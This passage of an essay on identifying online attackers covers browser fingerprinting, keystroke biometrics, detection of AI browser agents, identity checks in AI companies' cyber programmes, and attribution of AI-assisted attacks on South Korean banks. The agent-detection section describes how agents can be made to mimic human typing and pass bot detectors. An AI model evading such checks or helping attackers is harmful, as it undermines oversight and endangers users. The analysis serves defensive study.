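An unusual combination of browser features can also provide more information than its parts. Eckersley's *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* gives the example of a browser with an add-on that blocked Flash, a plugin that sites once used to list a computer's fonts. The browser reported that it had Flash but returned no fonts. Either fact alone was ordinary, but very few browsers showed both.

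### Why two studies disagree about uniqueness

Eckersley collected fingerprints in early 2010 through a website that let people test how identifiable their browsers were. *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) was a much larger study that used a weather page and a political news page on one of France's 15 most popular websites.

| | Eckersley | Gómez-Boix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
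| Fingerprints | 470,161 | 2,067,942 |
| Visitors | People interested in online privacy | General readers who accepted cookies |
| Unique fingerprints | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Average information from plugin list | 15.4 bits | 9.5 bits |
| Average information from time zone | 3.0 bits | 0.2 bits |

Part of the gap comes from sample size, since a fingerprint is less likely to be unique in a larger sample. Gómez-Boix and colleagues tested this by drawing smaller samples to match a 2016 study, in which 89.4 per cent of about 119,000 fingerprints were unique. In the smaller samples, 56 per cent of computers and 29 per cent of mobile devices had unique fingerprints, so sample size does not explain the whole gap.

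The visitors also differed, because people who visit a site about tracking are more likely to run Linux or change their browser settings, which makes them stand out. On the French site, 98 per cent of users had the same time zone and nearly as many had French as their first language, so those traits were almost useless for telling users apart. Browser makers were also phasing out plugins, the most revealing trait on computers. When Gómez-Boix and colleagues simulated every computer having the same plugin list, the share of computers with a unique fingerprint fell from 35.7 to 16.5 per cent.

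The French data also show that adding up the information from each trait is misleading. The averages sum to about 54 bits, far more than the 33 needed to pick out one person on Earth. If the traits had been independent, almost every fingerprint should have been unique, but two thirds were not.

The 66 per cent may not stay hidden, though. Gómez-Boix and colleagues took computers that shared a fingerprint with more than 50 others and changed one trait, such as the browser's language list. More than 85 per cent became unique. Someone who adds Spanish to a French browser may become easy to recognise without doing anything suspicious.

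A fingerprint can also be useful without being unique. Eckersley estimated that the browsers in the 2010 study carried at least 18.1 bits of identifying information on average, enough to narrow a million devices down to three or four. A service that also has the network address can usually identify which of those devices is connecting.

Phones are harder to tell apart because so many people own the same model. About 59 per cent of the mobile fingerprints in the French study belonged to groups of more than 50 identical fingerprints, and the largest group contained 13,241. A service that blocked that fingerprint to stop one criminal would also block thousands of other people.

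### Browsers that resist, and attackers who lie

Fingerprints change when people update their software, travel or plug in a new screen. *SoK: Advances and Open Problems in Web Tracking*, a 2025 review, reports that 80 per cent change within ten days. A tracker can often follow the changes. In Eckersley's study, a simple program matched new fingerprints to old ones, and 99.1 per cent of its guesses were correct. However, the study was done before browsers began working against fingerprinting.

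Firefox now reports the same device details for many users, which makes them harder to tell apart. According to Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025), standardising the reported number of processor cores, screen size and touch capabilities cut the share of users who looked unique from roughly 35 to 20 per cent. These figures are Mozilla's own. Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections* says these defences first appeared in private browsing and strict mode. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) then announced uniform screen, touch and canvas results for all users of Firefox 151. Mozilla avoids stronger measures because they would break websites such as calendars, which need the user's real time zone.

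Other browsers add random variation. *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (2026) describes how Brave randomly alters the results that fingerprinting scripts read, and how Safari turned on its own protections by default in 2025. With random values, one device may look different on each visit, and a login system may not recognise its owner. Uniform values instead make different devices look alike, so a defender can no longer tell them apart.

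*Browser Fingerprinting Using WebAssembly* (Guri and Fibert, 2025) describes a newer fingerprinting method that identifies browsers by how they carry out calculations, memory operations and input-output tasks. WebAssembly is a low-level language that runs inside the browser at close to the machine's full speed. A person who hides their screen size may still be recognisable by how their machine performs.

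Attackers can also fake the values that make up a fingerprint. Skyvern, an open-source AI agent that operates a web browser, reported a New York time zone and a 1920 × 1080 screen when researchers ran it on a Mac with a Los Angeles time zone and a smaller screen. A criminal who can change these values for each account can make one computer look like many. Fingerprinting therefore works best on attackers who take no precautions and on ordinary users, who rarely know it is happening.

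### Recognising a person by typing

Behavioural biometrics are meant to recognise the person using the device. For typing, software records when each key goes down and comes up, then calculates *hold times* (how long each key stays pressed) and the gaps between one key and the next. A 12-character password can yield 66 such timings when the software includes combinations of two and three keys. Mouse recognition similarly uses the pointer's speed, path and pauses.

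The user first types several samples, which the software combines into a *template* of their usual typing rhythm. At each later login, the software measures how far the new sample is from the template. One common method divides each timing's difference from the template by how much that timing normally varies, then adds up the results.

Suppose a user normally holds "t" for 90 milliseconds, give or take 10, and today holds it for 120. That adds 3 units of distance. If the gap before the next key is usually 150 milliseconds, give or take 50, and today it is 200, that adds 1 more. The service accepts the login if the total, here 4, is below a *threshold* it has chosen.

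A stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but rejects more genuine users. Researchers often summarise a system by its *equal error rate*. *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (2023) explains that this is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts impostors at the same rate as it wrongly rejects genuine users.

*KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) is the largest public benchmark, built from the typing of more than 185,000 people. Each participant copied 15 English sentences. The systems used five as the template and the other ten as login attempts. The benchmark tested them on 15,000 desktop users and 5,000 mobile users who were not in the training data. The best system performed as follows.

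| | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 3.33% | 3.61% |
| Genuine samples rejected when 10% of impostors get in | 0.51% | 0.60% |
| Genuine samples rejected when 1% get in | 11.96% | 17.44% |
| Genuine samples rejected when 0.1% get in | 44.17% | 63.62% |

An equal error rate near 3 per cent is impressive for a few seconds of typing. But the table also shows that a service strict enough to let in only one impostor in a thousand would turn away almost half of its genuine desktop users.

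Setting a separate threshold for each person brought the desktop equal error rate down to 0.77 per cent. This figure is optimistic because Stragapede and colleagues calculated each person's best threshold from the same samples they used to measure the errors. The conditions were also favourable, because each person typed everything in one sitting on one device, and the "impostors" were other participants, who had no reason to copy anyone's rhythm.

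Keystroke recognition becomes much less accurate as the stored template ages. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks, and tested four recognition methods on templates of different ages. Equal error rates ranged from 14.6 to 27.2 per cent when the template and the login came from the same week, and from 25.5 to 37.1 per cent when they were seven weeks apart. Even the same-week rates are well above those in the larger benchmark, probably in part because a password of 6 to 12 characters provides less typing data than a whole sentence.

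The method that was most accurate at the start stayed the most accurate throughout. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a service should choose the most accurate method and deal with ageing by collecting new samples regularly. A service that uses typing as a defence therefore has to keep recording each user's typing for as long as they have an account.

How much a match proves also depends on how the attacker got access to the account. A thief who logs in with a stolen password should type differently from the owner's template, so the check can detect the difference. But if the 100 attackers on the service with one million accounts opened their accounts themselves, the templates record their own typing and they will pass the check.

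Typing could still help show that one person controls several accounts, as Stragapede and colleagues mention, but the number of errors grows with the number of comparisons. If a service compared a known attacker's typing with about a million other accounts, at a threshold that wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of strangers, it would get about 1,000 false matches. On the desktop figures above, it would also miss 44 per cent of the attacker's other accounts.

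### AI agents at the keyboard

Many sites use these signals for the easier task of telling people from programs. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven AI agents that use a browser on someone's behalf, including products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta. The agents booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum on a purpose-built website, with 1,000 trials each. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers. A classifier then had to decide whether each session came from a human or an agent, and if an agent, which one.

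| Data used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 418 browser features | 0.822 |
| 50 behavioural features | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.000 |

Browser fingerprints did less well because several agents run on ordinary browsers. On a Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude extension and the open-source Browser Use had identical fingerprints. The test probably made fingerprints look more useful than they are, since the students' computers were different from the ones that ran the agents. On a real site, an agent running on a customer's laptop would have the same browser fingerprint as the customer.

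Behaviour distinguished agents from the human students almost perfectly. Some agents pasted whole blocks of text. Others pressed keys less than 10 milliseconds apart, far faster than any student. The students typed with long, irregular gaps and often pressed one key before releasing the last. Agents' pages jumped instead of scrolling smoothly, and some agents clicked a button without first moving the pointer towards it.

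None of the agents was trying to pass as a person, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who do. Some of the telltale signs are also easy to change. Browser Use sets the time between keystrokes with a number in its source code, which anyone can replace with timings drawn from human typing. Claude normally filled in text fields without keystrokes, but pressed keys when instructed to. It still typed implausibly fast, but a prompt alone can change the behaviour that a detector relies on. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may act more like humans, and note that imitating human patterns already gets past basic bot detectors.

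The sample of people was also small, with only about 109 human sessions in the test portion. Even if the classifier made no mistakes on them, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 2.7 per cent, which would mean flagging up to 27,000 innocent users on the service with one million accounts.

Wang and colleagues also ran the agents against the commercial bot detection of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare caught one of the seven agents, while their own classifier caught all of them. The comparison favours their classifier because it had trained on recordings of those same agents on the same site. Still, the result suggests that a widely used product could miss most of the agents that customers were using in 2026.

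Detecting an AI agent is not a reliable way to identify an attacker, because a growing number of honest customers use agents to book flights. Agent detection also misses a patient criminal who types by hand.

### What login systems do with these signals

In *risk-based login*, a service combines such signals into a score. It lets a user in immediately if they enter the correct password on a familiar device in their usual city, but makes a further check if the device is new and the typing rhythm is unfamiliar. Banks and shops use similar scores to decide which payments to hold for review.

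Browser fingerprinting is common. Wang and colleagues cite a study which found that, among the 10,000 most popular websites, about 32 per cent of those that block automated crawlers use browser fingerprints to do so. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports that automated surveys miss up to 45 per cent of the fingerprinting sites that real users visit, largely because the sites block the survey software or sit behind consent banners.

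Vendors tend to describe how much data they collect. Eckersley quotes an analyst's summary, from around 2010, of several fraud-detection companies. One examined more than 100 parameters, including the difference in milliseconds between the customer's clock and the server's. Another advertised a reputation database covering millions of computers. Neither claim includes a measure of how much fraud the product stopped.

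Measuring how many attackers these methods catch would require records from a live service and later confirmation of which logins were thefts. Eckersley and Gómez-Boix et al. measured how distinctive browsers are, while the typing and agent studies tested recognition on volunteers. Their results make it plausible that an extra check on unfamiliar logins would stop some thieves who have only a password, but they can't show how many.

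### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very good detector runs into trouble when attackers are rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explains the problem with a medical test. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and the test is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. The chance that someone with a positive result is actually sick is:

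(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

About 1 per cent of the people who test positive have the disease. The test misdiagnoses a small share of healthy people, but there are so many of them that they make up nearly all the positive results. Axelsson argues that the false alarm rate therefore limits an intrusion detector more than the share of attacks it catches.

The service with one million accounts has the same base rate. In the test by Isak and Dressman, Magnet caught 75 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 168 harmless cases. At those rates, the service would get:

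- Attackers flagged: 0.75 × 100 = 75
- Innocent users flagged: 6/168 × 999,900 ≈ 35,700
- Share of flags that are right: 75 ÷ (75 + 35,700) ≈ 0.2 per cent

About one flag in 477 would identify an attacker. In the original test, where half the cases were attacks, about 95 per cent of flags were correct. For half of the service's flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0075 per cent, or one innocent user in 13,000.

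The estimate of 35,700 is rough. Six errors in 168 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 1.6 to 7.6 per cent, or between 16,000 and 76,000 innocent users flagged. The harmless cases in the test included failed attacks, which look more suspicious than most customer activity, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms. But Magnet's checklists fill up over time and never empty, so the number might rise over the years. Even if the false positive rate were ten times lower, about 98 per cent of flags would still be wrong.

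The same arithmetic applies to typing checks. In this example, the attackers have instead stolen the passwords to 100 accounts, and whoever controls each account logs in once. The table uses the best desktop results from the benchmark by Stragapede and colleagues.

| Typing threshold | Attackers caught | Genuine users flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (1% of impostors get in) | 99 | 119,600 | 0.08% |
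| Equal error rate | 97 | 33,300 | 0.29% |
| Loose (10% of impostors get in) | 90 | 5,100 | 1.7% |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one lets in nine more attackers but spares about 114,000 genuine users. A service with few attackers usually does better with a detector that misses some of them. These numbers come from people who typed everything in one sitting, so results on a live service would probably be worse.

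Bots are easier to detect than attackers partly because they are much more common. Wang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's estimate that AI bots made 8.7 per cent of requests for web pages in 2025. If a detector correctly classified 99 per cent of requests from bots and 99 per cent of all other requests, about 90 per cent of the requests it flagged would come from bots. The same software could look excellent when sold as a bot detector, yet be nearly useless on its own for finding the 100 attackers.

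### Second checks and mild responses

Even if only one in 477 flags is correct, a flag is still informative. Before the scan, any given account had a one in 10,000 chance of belonging to an attacker, so a flag makes that about 20 times as likely. Whether that is enough depends on what the service does with flagged accounts.

A second check can narrow the group further. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of the attackers who reach it and 1 per cent of the innocent users. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, about 68 attackers and 357 innocent users remain, so roughly one in six flagged users is an attacker. But the mistakes often overlap. For example, both checks may flag a security researcher whose work resembles an attack. If the second check flagged 20 per cent of the innocent users who reached it, more than 7,000 would remain, and fewer than 1 per cent of flagged users would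 be attackers.

The other option is a milder response. If the service closed every account that Magnet flagged, it would shut out about 476 innocent customers for each attacker. That makes sense only if stopping one attacker matters more than avoiding 476 wrongful closures. If the service instead asked every flagged customer for an extra login step that takes 20 seconds, they would lose about 200 hours in total. Many services would accept that delay to stop 75 attackers.

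However, an extra step stops only some attackers. Someone with a stolen password may be unable to approve the login on the owner's phone, but an attacker who opened the account can easily approve it. The service will then have inconvenienced 35,700 people without stopping that attacker. Against such attackers, the service needs to limit what a flagged account can do, for example by delaying large payments.

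*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms when hackers are a tiny share of users. In that situation, acting on every alarm is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. Waiting lets a service gather more evidence before it acts, but it also gives a real attacker more time and requires the service to keep watching people who are mostly innocent.

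At the loose threshold, the typing check wrongly challenges a genuine user in about 0.5 per cent of logins. Someone who logs in 250 times a year would face one or two unnecessary challenges, which is tolerable if they are spread roughly evenly across users.

### Who gets flagged most

Some users, such as people with privacy tools, bear more of this burden than others. If their browser deletes its cookies and changes its fingerprint, the service may treat every visit as a login from a new device. Some privacy tools also make their users easier to single out. Eckersley found 378 browsers that identified themselves as iPhones but had Flash installed, which no iPhone supported. A fraud detector could reasonably treat such a mismatch as a sign of deception, though the user may only have wanted to avoid advertisers.

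Detectors may also mistake disabled people for machines. Someone who dictates text produces whole phrases without pressing a key, and someone who navigates a page with a keyboard or a switch may activate buttons without moving a pointer. Wang and colleagues found the same signs in AI agents, but their human participants were all undergraduates. A person with a tremor, or whose condition varies from day to day, may also type too irregularly to match a template. Stragapede and colleagues compared accuracy by age and sex but not by disability, so the size of this problem is unknown.

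They consider the differences they did find small compared with those in face recognition. On desktop computers, the best system made errors in 3.2 per cent of comparisons for men aged 18 to 26 but 5.6 per cent for women aged 45 to 79, a rate about 1.7 times as high. Most participants were native English speakers in the United States, so the study can't rule out larger gaps elsewhere.

Shared devices cause a different kind of error. When several people use a computer in a library, a hostel or a family home, the service may count their failed logins as one person's. It may also flag their accounts as a possible fraud ring because they share a device. If one of those people is an attacker, blocking the device also blocks the others, who may have no other way to get online.

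A single false positive rate doesn't show how errors are distributed among users. A rate of 1 per cent could mean that every user faces a needless challenge once in a hundred logins, or that one user in a hundred faces one at every login. A service that tracks only the average could not tell which was happening.

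## When does a defender need to know who someone is?

A service can slow, restrict or close an account using only its account number, without learning who owns it. A name helps when the service wants to keep a banned user from coming back, check a claim about the user's job, or hand a case to an employer, the police or a court. Defenders look for names when they verify identity before granting access and when they attribute an attack afterward.

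Keeping a banned user out doesn't strictly require a name. In principle, an anonymous credential that limits each person to one account could work as well as a passport. Checking someone's qualifications anonymously is harder, since certificates and employment records usually carry a name. Police also need to identify the person behind an account before they can make an arrest.

### How AI companies check their users

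Anthropic and OpenAI check who wants to use their models for advanced security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the capabilities that help a security team find and fix a flaw can also help a criminal exploit it. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cyber work. On 6 October 2026, the company expanded the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes those blocks for approved customers. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes the program's three tiers.

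| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

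An individual needs a passport or another government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Companies that want Red Team Access must attest that they run background checks. An in-house team must also name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

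Defenders can review code and patch known flaws without the programme. So hardening that requires no data about a service's users is also mostly open to defenders who prefer not to show identification.

Anthropic monitors the programme's members more closely. It keeps their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff may review whatever the automated safety checks flag. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can use the programme with zero data retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which security specialists accept more surveillance in return for models without the usual filters.

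OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which governs access to Daybreak, its cybersecurity initiative. In June 2026 it had three levels. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got more precise safeguards, and a smaller group could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for authorised offensive testing. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, and ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, along with the risks. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, and customers can't get the specialised model just by paying for it.

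Anthropic also introduced identity checks for some people who had not applied for anything. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that from 8 July the company could ask for a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie, and a template of the user's facial geometry. A spokesperson said the checks would apply only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would give them a way to appeal. An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks.

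An innocent user is better off with a ban they can appeal than with one they can't. But an identity check repeats the errors of the detector that triggers it. If the service with one million accounts demanded a passport from everyone Magnet flagged, it would collect documents from tens of thousands of innocent users, and many of the attackers might have valid passports too.

### What the checks can achieve

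The main argument for checking identity before access is that a legitimate tester and a criminal can send a model the same request. An AI provider that knows nothing about them has to help both or refuse both. Evidence that the applicant works for a testing firm, and that the server's owner has agreed to the test, gives the provider a reason to treat them differently. Anthropic asks applicants to make sure that the name on their evidence matches the person or organisation it is verifying, so the name links the evidence to the applicant in a way that an account number couldn't.

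The other argument is that identity checks make bans harder to evade. If an attacker can open a new account with a fresh email address in ten minutes, a ban delays them by only ten minutes. If a new account requires an identity document, the attacker has to borrow, buy or forge one each time. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after the distillation campaigns, which relied on fraudulent accounts. People who have shown a passport also know that the police could trace them later, which may deter some of them.

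Limiting the check to one risky feature makes it much less intrusive. Suppose 10,000 of the service's one million customers want a security-testing tool, and the 100 attackers are among them. The service would collect 10,000 sets of documents instead of a million. Monitoring flags would also be right more often, because one in 100 of the tool's users would be an attacker, compared with one in 10,000 of all customers. At Magnet's test rates, the service would flag 75 attackers and about 354 innocent users, so roughly one flag in six would be right, compared with one in 477 across the whole service.

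Most of that improvement would come from having a separate application, not from the names. A service could get the same base rate by asking customers to switch the tool on for an unnamed account. Names would also let the service check qualifications and give it some protection against returning users. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a figure in its programme description for how much misuse the identity checks prevent, so the size of that extra benefit is hard to judge.

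### People shut out and people who get in anyway

Identity checks exclude some legitimate defenders. A freelance penetration tester, who breaks into systems with their owners' permission, can apply to Anthropic as an individual, but only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to screen out criminals, but an honest new firm may fail them. Someone without a government photo ID can't complete the individual check.

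Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. An organisation whose application fails can reapply after seven days and keep using the ordinary models meanwhile, but those models block much of the work it applied to do. A foreign organisation that needs the top tier also depends on a review involving the US government. Every verified user also has to trust companies with identity documents that are a target for thieves.

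An attacker can pass an identity check with someone else's identity, as the North Korean IT workers did to get jobs. CrowdStrike, a US security company, found that the volume of attacks from the scheme doubled in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The company also helped the FBI disrupt several *laptop farms* used in the scheme (CrowdStrike, 2026). In a typical laptop farm, an accomplice in the United States keeps employers' computers running, and the workers control them from abroad.

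Such a worker could get access to a restricted model through an employer. On Anthropic's Team plans, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation once the company approves it, so the check depends partly on how well the employer screens its hires. A thief could also steal a verified customer's login, so the checks on people depend on account security too. Anthropic addresses this with ordinary hardening. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived access keys.

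An attacker can also avoid the companies that check who their customers are. In the autumn 2026 attacks on South Korean financial firms, the attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese AI tool that carries out practice attacks to find security gaps. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the main model was DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 were also used. No single company could have stopped all of this by checking its own customers.

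Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own hardware without an identity check. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) gives the example of Kolibri, which the German company Aleph Alpha released on 3 October 2026 under a permissive licence. Kolibri is aimed at public bodies and industry, and its release doesn't show that it is good at hacking. If restricted models are much better at attacks than freely available ones, identity checks deny criminals something valuable. If the gap is small, the checks mostly burden honest applicants.

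### From the same tool to a state

After an attack, investigators can draw conclusions at several levels, and a name comes in only at the higher ones.

| Conclusion | Typical evidence | What defenders or governments can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The same tool | Matching code or settings | Block the tool and fix the flaws it uses |
| The same group | Shared servers, methods and targets | Block the servers and warn likely victims |
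| A particular person | Chat logs, payments, documents | Dismiss, sue, arrest or prosecute the person |
| A state | Intelligence, links to officials or contractors | Impose sanctions or protest publicly |

Rid and Buchanan (2015), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty rather than a problem that is either solved or unsolved. They divide it into tactical questions about how an attack happened, operational questions about its overall design and the attacker's profile, and strategic questions about who was responsible and why. They argue that technical evidence alone is not enough to attribute an attack, and that how far a government pursues attribution depends on the political stakes. A defender who only wants to fix the vulnerability can often stop after the tactical questions.

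Each level also has its own errors. For example, two attackers may use the same tool. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that used ARTEX against several high-value targets. Investigators who treated the tool as unique to one group could have blamed that group for the bank thefts in South Korea.

Groups are also hard to separate. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* splits what the company had tracked as one North Korean group into three. Two target cryptocurrency businesses and the third spies on industrial, logistics and defence companies, but all three share tools and servers. The distinction helps defenders because a cryptocurrency exchange and an arms manufacturer can each prepare for the group most likely to attack it without knowing any member's name.

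Knowing that a state is behind an attack may change a defender's work very little. In the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), ten agencies from seven countries blamed a data-theft campaign on hackers linked to the Chinese government, with support from a company called Integrity Technology Group. The agencies recommend turning off unused services, checking what people type into web forms, requiring multi-factor login and installing patches promptly, all of which would help against almost any intruder. The eight flaws they list have catalogue numbers from 2014 to 2023 and need fixing whoever the attacker is.

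The agencies also published technical traces of the campaign, which other organisations can search for in their own systems. Those traces and any software patches would work equally well if the agencies had called the attackers "Group 7" instead of naming a state, though knowing that a state is behind an attack may persuade a power company to patch sooner.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The South Korean case produced a lead on a specific person, but it was unconfirmed. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) appeared on 7 October, a little over a week after the attacks began. The attacker broke into a service that brokers use to track loans at one bank, and got into another through a mobile work system for employees.

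The thefts differed greatly in size. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools and a China suspect*, puts the number of customers affected at about 25,000 for Shinhan Bank and 119 for KB Kookmin Bank. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports 40,000 people affected at Yegaram Savings Bank. These numbers come from the banks and the press. CrowdStrike did not confirm how many organisations the attacker had breached.

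As Coker explains, CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a single network address. The server there was running ARTEX and had a folder that anyone on the internet could open. The folder contained a file of instructions in Chinese telling an AI model how to test systems for weaknesses. The file included a second address, in Hong Kong. The server at that address had more open folders, which held ARTEX settings and the history of the attacker's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

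In one session, the user asked for a security researcher's CV and supplied personal details, including an age of 26, a university and a home in Guangdong province. In other sessions, the user asked where people sell stolen Korean data.

CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money. The Korea Times quotes the company as basing this on the Chinese-developed tool and the Chinese-language prompts. CrowdStrike did not connect the attacks to any group it tracks. Coker reports that the company considered the personal details in the session likely to be the attacker's, while Stanciuc reports that the company could not firmly link them to the attacker.

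There are good reasons for caution. A date of birth elsewhere in the chats did not match the age of 26. Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about it, though his denial proves little either way. Someone can also ask an AI model to write a CV for a friend, or give it invented details. As of 8 October, the authorities had not named or charged anyone.

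Avis argues that the case weakens the argument for identity checks, because CrowdStrike found its suspect through the attacker's own files, without a register of AI users. The point is fair on privacy, since CrowdStrike could follow one attacker from server to server without collecting documents from millions of innocent people. But the method worked only because the attacker was careless, and it has produced a lead but no arrest. Avis also applies CrowdStrike's "moderate confidence" to the suspected individual, when the company used the phrase for the attacker's language and motive.

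The banks could protect themselves without knowing the suspect's name by repairing the services the attacker had entered, blocking the known addresses and warning their customers. South Korea's Financial Services Commission issued a consumer alert about phishing and loan scams the day before CrowdStrike published its findings. Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, reports CrowdStrike's view that poor security had let the attacker in. If so, anyone else could get in the same way.

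An arrest could still protect people by stopping the attacker from selling the data or moving on to another bank. If the suspect does live in Guangdong, though, South Korean police would depend on the Chinese authorities to make the arrest.

### Naming people from what they write

Language models may soon make personal attribution easier, even when the attacker hasn't left folders open. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify people from pseudonymous writing. In one test, the models had to match accounts on the technology forum Hacker News with LinkedIn profiles. In others, they had to match separate sets of Reddit posts by the same user. At best, the models found 68 per cent of the true matches at 90 per cent precision. The best earlier method found almost none at that precision.

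If those rates applied to the 100 attackers on the service, investigators would get about 68 correct names and eight wrong ones. That list could help them decide whom to investigate further, but accusing everyone on it would be reckless. The method could also work much less well on attackers. It can find a match only if the person has written something under another identity, and a careful criminal may write very little or let a model do the writing. If the attacker's real profile is not among the candidates, any name the model returns will be wrong.

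People who aren't hiding from the police may be easier to identify than those who are, because they take fewer precautions. Someone who discusses an illness or criticises an employer under a pseudonym has often left plenty of other writing online. Pseudonymous data therefore offers less protection than it did before this research. A service that stores messages under random account numbers may already hold enough text for someone else to identify many of its users.

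### Insiders and repeat offenders

Knowing who an outside attacker is, then, helps more with punishment and deterrence than with hardening. Deterrence reduces attacks if criminals expect to be caught, but it doesn't make the system harder to break into.

Insiders are the clearest exception. When an employee steals data, the company has to find out who did it and remove their access. It usually has the employee's name already, and linking the theft to a staff account is enough to block further access. Legal identity matters when the company wants to dismiss the person or check whether they are who they claimed to be. The North Korean workers' attack depended on false identities, so an employer who had discovered the deception at the interview would have prevented it.

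Repeat offenders are a weaker exception. A single service needs only a label that is hard to replace to recognize them, but companies need a shared identifier to do so across services, and a legal name is an obvious choice. An arrest goes further because it can protect every future victim, including those with poor security.

However, a shared list of names works badly against people who use stolen ones. Suppose a company discovers that a remote worker was an impostor and passes the name on to other employers. The impostor can apply for the next job under a different name, but the person whose identity was stolen has to keep using theirs and may find that nobody will hire them.

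## Is collecting data about a person already an action on that person?

An employer who adds a stolen name to a shared blacklist acts on the name's real owner, even if the owner never finds out. It is less obvious that a service acts on a customer by storing a profile of her typing that nobody opens. If storing the profile does count as an action on her, an AI told only to harden the service needs further permission before it builds one.

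Acting on a person does not necessarily wrong them. A paramedic who treats an unconscious stranger acts on the stranger without asking, and is right to do so. Someone could likewise accept that a service acts on its users by profiling them and still think the profiling is justified.

### An argument in four premises

1. Some defences single out individuals and keep records of them.
2. Keeping such a record changes what others can do to the person, and how the person stands towards the record-keeper.
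3. Changing someone's position in this way without their agreement is an action on them.
4. Permission to harden a system does not include permission to act on people.

If all four are true, a mandate that permits only hardening does not permit these defences. They may still be legitimate, but they need permission from another source, such as a broader instruction or the users' agreement.

The first premise describes the top three rungs of the ladder of data. "Singling out" can mean telling one user apart from the rest or marking one user as a suspect. The argument needs only the first sense, so the premise is less accusing than it sounds. A service that profiles all of its one million accounts tells every user apart from the rest, but it marks nobody as a suspect until it flags an account.

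Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems specialist, coined the word *dataveillance* for this kind of record-keeping in 1986. He defines it as the systematic monitoring of people's actions or communications through information technology, which doesn't require anyone to watch them directly. His 1988 paper, *Information technology and dataveillance*, distinguishes personal dataveillance, which follows a known individual, from mass dataveillance, which covers a group, usually to find individuals of interest. A defensive AI that profiles every account carries out mass dataveillance. *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, by the US privacy scholar Daniel Solove, also counts recording as surveillance. Its example is a website that monitors a visitor's cursor movements, one of the signals that behavioural biometrics use.

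Solove's categories also help with the second premise. On the blog TeachPrivacy, Solove explains that combining pieces of data can reveal facts a person never expected anyone to know, and that careless storage leaves people more open to fraud and identity theft. A company can also reuse the data for a purpose the person never agreed to. A customer faces these risks from a typing profile only once the service creates one. She then depends on the service to keep it safe, and if it leaks, she can't change how she types as easily as she could change a password.

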